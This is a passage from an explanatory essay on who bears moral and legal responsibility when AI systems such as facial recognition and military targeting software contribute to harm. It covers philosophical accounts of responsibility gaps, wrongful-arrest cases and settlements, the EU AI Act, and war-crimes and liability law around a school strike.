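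In their view, people on both sides of the debate treat several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps:

- **Blame:** nobody is culpable for a harm.
- **Personal explanation:** people can't explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't say why software recommended a diagnosis.
- **Public explanation:** citizens can't find out why an agency made a decision, perhaps because a private contractor keeps its software secret.
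- **Prevention:** engineers, managers or users don't realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the training or motivation to do it.

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. More transparent software could help the doctor, but it won't make a contractor disclose anything. Compensation helps victims, but a company that can easily afford it may have little reason to prevent the next accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would require organisations to ensure that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands what it can and can't do, and knows that others may rightly hold them to account for what the system does. The colonel could meet this condition if he understood what 30,000 clean trials do not rule out. The rule would be fair only if that person also had the power to keep the system switched off.

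Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where moral duties conflict and every option leaves something wrong. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. Leaving it to a machine could spare the doctor guilt and unfair blame, but only if people then stop looking for a culprit. Danaher limits his argument to reliable systems and wants an open discussion before anyone hands over the choice, since organisations could otherwise use a complicated machine to hide their own part in a harm.

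His argument doesn't cover the farmer's death. The software got a fact wrong, and nobody faced a conflict of duties over whether to shoot a man carrying a saw. Setting the threshold is closer to a tragic choice, since a lower threshold stops more attackers but kills more farmers. But people made that choice, with plenty of time to think.

### Whether a just war needs someone to blame

Sparrow gives two main reasons for his further premise. The first is respect. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted. The second is practical, since courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the people responsible.

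The first reason supports a duty to explain more strongly than it supports a need for blame. The colonel can tell the farmer's family who decided to use the gun and why, even if he did nothing wrong. The second reason requires blame, but only for people who act wrongly, and a court could still punish a colonel who put the gun beside a busy farm. Sparrow also accepts that wars involve accidents for which nobody is responsible, and he objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Even on his premise, one death at a remote depot would therefore not be enough to condemn the sentry gun.

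Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow's premise but propose a way to satisfy it. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. It makes clear who must explain a wrongful killing, and perhaps who must resign, and it is less unfair than punishing a junior officer who had no choice. But promising to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it. For example, if a developer hides a fault from a general who has accepted responsibility, the developer is still the one who did wrong.

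### Many hands

Kiener thinks there are too many responsible people rather than too few. On his account, someone has to answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they fulfilled that duty. If a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the people who have to answer may include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, the designers of the warning display and the person in the driving seat. They can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care, so Kiener distinguishes the duty to answer from strict liability in law, where proof of care is no defence.

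Other philosophers deny that a blameless person has to answer for an accident. David Shoemaker argues that the lorry driver does not, because the child's death doesn't reflect anything about the driver's judgement. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), argue that such disputes continue much older debates about responsibility. Philosophers still disagree about how much weight to give reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards people for what they do. If blame is mainly about such feelings, a family with nobody to resent has lost something, but a full explanation may be enough if its main purpose is to learn why the death happened and prevent another.

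Even if many people owe the family an explanation, the family may not get one, since each person can refer them to the next. Political theorists call a version of this the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described in 1980. In a large organisation, many people contribute to a harm, and each contribution may be too small to justify serious blame. The Minab strike, in which an outdated record passed through several reviews, may be an example.

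The problem of many hands differs from the responsibility gap of Matthias and Sparrow because the people involved may all be at fault. Suppose the sentry gun's developers left pruning saws out of the training pictures, the testers noticed but mentioned it only near the end of their report, and the colonel skipped that page. Each made a fairly small mistake, and any one of them could have prevented the death by doing better. AI worsens the problem by adding contributors, such as data suppliers, and by making it harder to work out what each contributed.

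Someone who contributes only a little to a harm can still deserve much of the blame. If five people deliberately push an occupied car off a cliff when three could have done it, none of them made the difference, but each deserves far more than a fifth of the blame for a murder. Blame depends on what each person knew, intended and could have done, and isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. Assigning it is therefore harder when the contributors didn't know about each other's mistakes. An organisation can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who must check what, and recording whether they did.

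### The moral crumple zone

The opposite worry is that people will find someone to blame too easily. Madeleine Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person near the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the people who own and control it. In Danaher's account of Elish's work on automated driving, the blame falls on users who typically have no say in how the system works. In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process that followed for relying on a narrow idea of control that focused on the operator in the car.

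Suppose a police force uses live facial recognition at a railway station. Its policy requires officers to treat any score above 0.75 as a confirmed identification and to detain the person until a fingerprint check. An officer has learned in training that the software compares faces better than people do. He receives an alert with a score of 0.82 and stops a woman, who says he has the wrong person and shows him her driving licence. The policy includes a warning that wanted people often carry false papers, so he detains her. Five hours later, a fingerprint check clears her. Newspapers print the officer's name, and the force opens disciplinary proceedings against him.

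Sparrow raised a similar problem in 2007 when he asked whether a fighter pilot is still responsible for destroying an aircraft if a computer wrongly labelled it as hostile and the pilot had to rely on that label. Like the pilot, the officer made the final decision, so he had some control. But he had little evidence against the match, and his employer had told him to discount the evidence he did have. A conscientious officer with the same training would probably have done the same. The officer owes the woman an explanation and an apology, but he deserves little blame.

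The people who adopted the policy deserve more blame than the officer. If the software raises 2,000 alerts a year above 0.75 and 1% of them are false, the policy will lead to about 20 wrongful detentions a year. The officer couldn't know that this alert was one of the false ones, but his superiors could have estimated the total before they issued the policy. They controlled the risk in Himmelreich's sense, and they had time to reduce it, for example by requiring a second check before detention.

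| Question | Sentry gun at a remote depot | Officer who followed the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | The gun, and the people who built and deployed it | The officer, the software and the people who adopted the policy |
| Who deserves blame? | Probably nobody | Mainly the people who adopted the policy |
| Who owes an explanation? | The colonel, and then the developers and testers | The officer and his superiors |
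| Who should pay, morally speaking? | The army, which chose to impose the risk | The police force, for the same reason |

The sentry gun case comes closest to a responsibility gap, though any gap is only in blame. Himmelreich's account fits this case best, because the colonel has to answer for a risk that he may have been right to take. The officer's case has no such gap, because his superiors are at fault. He becomes a moral crumple zone if the force punishes him and leaves the policy alone. If a committee based the policy on a vendor's unchecked figures, it is also a case of many hands.

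The officer would be more blameworthy if the woman were plainly twenty years older than the person in the watchlist photograph, or if the policy had required him to treat alerts only as leads, as the written policy did in the Dillon case. An officer who ignored the age gap or the policy could not fairly call himself a scapegoat. Police forces also have a reason not to excuse officers completely, since an officer who never has to answer for a detention has less reason to look at the driving licence. A fairer policy would list what officers must check before they detain someone, and protect them from punishment if they reasonably let a matched person go.

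## Who answers in law

A court hearing the case of the woman wrongfully detained at the railway station would decide whether she can prove that a particular defendant broke a particular rule, and whether anything protects that defendant from liability. These questions are separate from who deserves blame, so a victim with a strong moral complaint can lose, and a state may owe compensation even if none of its soldiers committed a crime.

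| Defendant | What the victim or prosecutor must prove | Main shield |
|---|---|---|
| American police officer | An arrest without probable cause, or a warrant obtained by misleading a judge | Qualified immunity |
| American city | Its policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation | It isn't liable merely for employing the officer |
| English police force | An unlawful detention, or rules that leave officers too much discretion | Reasonable suspicion, or a detailed written policy |
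| Vendor | A defect that caused the harm | The customer's own decision, and special defences for military suppliers |
| Military commander | A crime of their own, or a failure to stop or punish subordinates' crimes | An honest mistake about the target |
| State at war | Its forces broke the law of armed conflict | Usually no court can hear the claim |

### American police officers and their cities

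Most American lawsuits over wrongful arrests rely on Section 1983, a federal civil-rights statute from 1871. The claimant has to prove that someone using state authority violated their constitutional rights, for example by arresting them without probable cause.

A warrant makes this harder, because the officer can point out that a judge approved the arrest. Under the test from *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court case, the claimant must show that the officer misled the judge deliberately or recklessly, and that an honest application would not have established probable cause. In Dillon's case, a court would add the missing facts to the application, including the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer, and decide whether it still justified an arrest. If the investigator left those facts out through carelessness alone, Dillon would fail the test even if the corrected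 application did not establish probable cause.

Under qualified immunity, an officer who violated someone's rights pays no damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time, which usually means that an earlier court decision had condemned very similar conduct. The rule against recklessly misleading a judge is long established, so immunity gives little protection to an officer who broke it. It gives more protection to a detective who got a warrant by honestly reporting a face match and a line-up, because he can argue that no binding decision had found the two together insufficient. The judge who signed the warrant has absolute immunity. An innocent person may therefore spend weeks in jail after a complete and honest warrant application and have nobody to sue.

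A city can't claim qualified immunity, but someone suing it has to trace the violation to the city's policy, custom or training. A good rule therefore helps protect a city even if its officers ignore it. Jacksonville Beach can point to its written policy that matches are only leads, and Dillon would then have to show that the city tolerated violations or failed to train its officers.

### What Robert Williams and Randal Reid obtained

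Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched the security footage with his driving-licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the footage then picked him from a line-up. Williams alleged that the detective had misled the judge by leaving out facts, and that the city had no policy on face recognition and hadn't trained its officers in the risks (ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*). The police replied that general policies on technology, identification and arrests had guided officers at the time (WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*).

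The case ended in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The settlement took more than three years, and Williams didn't get what he wanted most, an end to the department's use of the technology (Michigan Public, 2024, *It didn't make sense at all*).

The policy changes were more unusual than the money. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full agreement. The rule against arresting someone on a face match and a line-up alone is only one of several:

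- Police need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold a photo line-up at all.
- The line-up can't contain a photograph from the face search, and the officer running it mustn't know who the suspect is.
- The witness must have seen the culprit in person.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanders must approve an arrest in writing.
- Any warrant request must include a report on the search, with the original picture and any features that make the result less reliable.

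The report on the search also warns that a result is always false if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database. It has a box for the number of candidates the software returned, but none for the similarity score. Leaving out the score prevents a judge from mistaking "93%" for a probability, but it also hides whether the next candidate scored almost as high. The department may now run searches only for serious violent crimes and home invasions, so a shoplifting case like Williams's wouldn't qualify.

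Detroit also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed a facial recognition search between February 2017 and August 2023. If police had only a match, or a match and a line-up, they must tell the prosecutor. ACLU (2024) notes that prosecutors may then pass the information to defence lawyers, which could help people who never knew that software had picked them out.

The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and Detroit can't weaken the new protections before then. But only the parties can ask the court to enforce it, so anyone else whom Detroit police arrest in breach of the rules would have to file their own lawsuit. Detroit admitted no liability. The settlement also sets no precedent, so it doesn't make any right "clearly established" for the next claimant.

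Randal Reid's case shows how easily police can leave software out of the record. Police near Atlanta arrested him in November 2022 on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a state he had never visited, and he spent six days in jail. A detective had identified him as a handbag thief with Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. The detective's affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source" and didn't mention the software, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A detective in Baton Rouge then used the identification to get another warrant. Reid accepted $200,000 from the sheriff's office in May 2025, and the office admitted no fault.

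The sheriff's office had also obtained warrants against two other people for the same theft, again citing a credible source, and later withdrew them. The same judge signed all of the warrants. The affidavits gave no sign that anyone had run a face search, so he could hardly have asked about picture quality or other possible matches.

### Two challenges to British police

In England and Wales, a person wrongly detained by police can sue for false imprisonment. The police then have to show that the detention was lawful, usually by proving that the officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The chief officer is liable for a constable's unlawful acts on duty, so the claimant, unlike someone suing an American city, doesn't need to identify a faulty policy. Police questioning doesn't count as detention if the person is free to walk away.

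The two best-known British cases challenged the rules for police use of facial recognition. In one, Ed Bridges, a campaigner, won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. South Wales Police had probably scanned his face while he was shopping and later at a protest, though nobody had stopped him. The court held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and that the force had breached its equality duty by not properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept details of its training data secret, but the court ruled that this didn't relieve the police of their duty. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, but it didn't ban the technology, and it rejected Bridges's argument that its use had been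 disproportionate.

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court and lost on 21 April 2026.

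The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy limits cameras to three uses: crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments. The judges thought this fixed the defects in the South Wales rules. They rejected the argument that "operational experience", one of the grounds for choosing a hotspot, left the decision to an officer's hunch.

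The court reviewed a policy from September 2024, about seven months after the police stopped Thompson, so it didn't assess the rules in force that day. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. The court said they had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of race discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The judges refused to consider expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras because the reports wouldn't show whether the policy was lawful, so a force can win such a case without proving that its cameras work well. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use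 of facial recognition*, reported that the decision was set to be appealed.

In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition. When the High Court ruled four months later, there was still no dedicated statute. The police relied on their common-law powers, general data protection and human rights law, and their own policies, which they can rewrite much more easily than Parliament can change a statute.

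### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

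Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. Routine London deployments, with more than 17,000 people on the watchlist, would be hard to justify under these rules.

Searches of recorded images remain legal, but the Act classes the software as high-risk. The duties on high-risk systems have been delayed and will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

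Agencies that use high-risk systems will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. When police search recorded images for a suspect or convicted person, they will generally need approval within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the crime. This exception could cover a search like the one that produced Dillon's name. The Act also forbids decisions that harm a person's legal position if they rest "solely" on the software's output, but adding a weak line-up might again be enough to comply.

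Under the stricter two-person rule, nobody may act on a match from a high-risk identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. The rule does not cover passport gates that only compare travellers with their own documents.

The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Regulators can investigate and impose fines, though each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could use software like Maven without following these rules, but the rules would apply if the police used the same software to find a suspect.

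### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Armed forces have a separate duty to check new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. States don't have to publish the results.

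It is less clear whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review, because it may not count as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare". The duty also does not specify when a changed system counts as new. The Cove recommends that Australia trigger another review when a vendor updates, retrains or replaces a model already in service. That seems sensible, because an update can change which objects a program recognises without changing its name or purpose.

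A review wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Minab strike. A Tomahawk missile can hit the point its crew chooses, which is normally enough to make the missile lawful. Maven might also pass, because staff can use it lawfully with up-to-date records. A more useful review would test the software together with its users, for example by giving them some outdated records and counting how many they approve.

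### When a mistaken strike is a crime

The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to attack civilians or civilian buildings intentionally, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent. A commander who attacks a school in the sincere belief that it is a barracks may therefore have committed no crime, even if a more careful officer would have avoided the mistake.

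Lawyers disagree about whether officers can be guilty of war crimes for acting recklessly, meaning that they see a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats serious violations of the laws of war as crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly, and Kumar's *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026) argues that recklessness at Minab may be criminal. Cox, a former US military lawyer, would exclude recklessness from war crimes. His *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (2020) concerns an American aircraft that destroyed a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members over that attack but prosecuted none, on the ground that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

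Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) suggests dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military code, as a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school.

| What the officer who approved the strike knew | ICC statute | If recklessness is enough | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
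| The building was now only a school | War crime | War crime | Offence |
| The record was very old and might well be wrong | Probably no crime | War crime | Offence, if the officer had a duty to check |
| Nothing, because someone else had dismissed the warning | No crime | No crime | Possibly an offence, if the officer should have checked |

The UN mission found that, in striking Minab, the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly, which it distinguished from simple negligence (Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*). But a court can convict only a person. If an analyst knew the building had changed and a commander knew only that it was on the list, their combined knowledge doesn't make either of them reckless. It therefore matters that senior commanders reportedly decided to bypass warnings about old data.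 A prosecutor would need to know who saw which warning, and whether it concerned this building or appeared beside hundreds of others.

**Command responsibility** covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by the people under them. Additional Protocol I applies it to those who knew of the crime or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. Under the ICC statute, the test for a military commander is whether they knew or "should have known". Both require a crime by a subordinate, so the doctrine doesn't apply if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake. Software can't count as the subordinate because it can't commit a crime. A commander who personally approved a strike may still be directly responsible for it.

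A commander who relies on intelligence staff still has their own duty to assess a target, as Völkerrechtsblog points out, and there is no reason to treat reliance on software more leniently. But a breach of that duty isn't automatically a war crime.

### What the United States owes for Minab

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, even if nobody identifies a guilty soldier. The victim's side has to show that the state's forces carried out the attack and broke a rule that binds the state. One such rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Attackers who skip a check they could have made break that rule, even if they honestly believe the target is military.

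In June, President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Lack of intent would be a defence to a charge of deliberately attacking a school, but not to the claim that US forces failed to verify the target. The government has a better argument that verification wasn't "feasible", because staff had so little time to check the targets. But the government chose that timetable, and it chose the school as a specific target. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) reports that planners had selected 13 structures, 12 of them inside the naval compound.

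The UN fact-finding mission asked US officials for information and a meeting but got no reply, so it had to infer what the Americans knew without their logs or witnesses. Its standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission's report doesn't bind anyone, but prosecutors could eventually use its findings in international courts, according to Gulf News.

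No international court clearly has jurisdiction over the case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, and the United States could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs both sides' consent. Iran sued there over Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, relying partly on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

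For now, any consequences depend on the US military. Its inquiry into Minab is a 15-6 investigation, which can lead to discipline. Admiral Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. In July, Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In September, officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for several months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

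### Suing the company

A vendor's contract can exclude any guarantee of accuracy, cap damages and make the customer responsible for checking results. These terms divide liability between the vendor and the customer. A person the police wrongly arrest is not a party to the contract and needs a separate claim, usually for negligence or a defective product.

People who sue a face search vendor over a wrongful arrest would have to prove that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and that this caused the arrest. The vendor can reply that every face search system sometimes returns the wrong person, that it told customers to treat results as leads, and that a detective made the decision. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Neither the Williams settlement nor the Reid settlement required the software's developer to pay. Williams sued the city, its police chief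 and the detective, and the money in Reid's case came from the sheriff's office.

A new EU directive counts software as a product, which rules out the last of these arguments in Europe for products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so a night in a cell doesn't qualify unless it causes one of these.

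Suppliers to the US military have additional protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter argued that its escape hatch was badly designed. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about but the government didn't.

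Even if Palantir's contract supports its claim that it isn't responsible for the data in Maven (Hindustan Times), the company might struggle to use the *Boyle* defence if it designed Maven's warnings itself, because it would have to show that the government had approved precise specifications for them. The defence would also require Palantir to have warned the government if the company knew, and the government didn't, that staff expected Maven to catch old records.

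The families at Minab would probably never get that far. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued both the US government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against in combat. By that logic, it wouldn't matter whether Maven was defective.

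### What a victim can find out

A person can't challenge a face match they don't know about. To test it, they also need the picture the police searched with, the other candidates and their scores, and a record of who reviewed the result. Few places provide all of this.

| Setting | Who learns that software was used | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| US criminal cases generally | The defence, if prosecutors consider the information favourable and important enough to disclose | Varies by court |
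| Detroit | The judge who receives a warrant request, and prosecutors if they bring charges | The picture, its flaws and the number of candidates |
| EU, under the high-risk rules | Someone who asks for an explanation of a decision with legal effects, unless the law restricts this right | The software's role in the decision, but not necessarily the logs |
| Armed conflict | Nobody outside the government has a general right to know | Whatever officials publish or leak |

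American courts have ruled differently on defendants' requests for details of face searches. Florida's courts refused to give Willie Allen Lynch the photographs of the other possible matches. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a face search, including the software, its error rates and the other possible matches. Disclosure rules protect people facing trial, but if prosecutors drop the charges early, as they did with Dillon, the person may have to sue to obtain the records.

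A claimant in a civil lawsuit can demand documents, and evidence obtained this way helped to show that Detroit had no policy when its police arrested Williams. But the claimant must first make specific allegations, which is difficult when the evidence is in the defendant's files. Dillon's lawyers, for example, could say only that they believed the police had photographed a computer screen.

The records also have to be kept until somebody asks for them. Detroit must keep its log of searches for at least one year, and the EU minimum is six months, but a claimant in Michigan has three years to bring a civil-rights suit. Police may keep logs for longer, and Detroit's audit used records going back seven years, but wrongful arrests can take years to become public. A sensible minimum would be at least as long as the time a victim has to sue.

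The EU will require high-risk identification systems to log the database, the picture that led to a match and the people who verified it. The requirement doesn't expressly cover the similarity score or the candidates that reviewers rejected. Without those, an investigator could identify the two people who approved a match but couldn't tell whether the software had also returned a better one.
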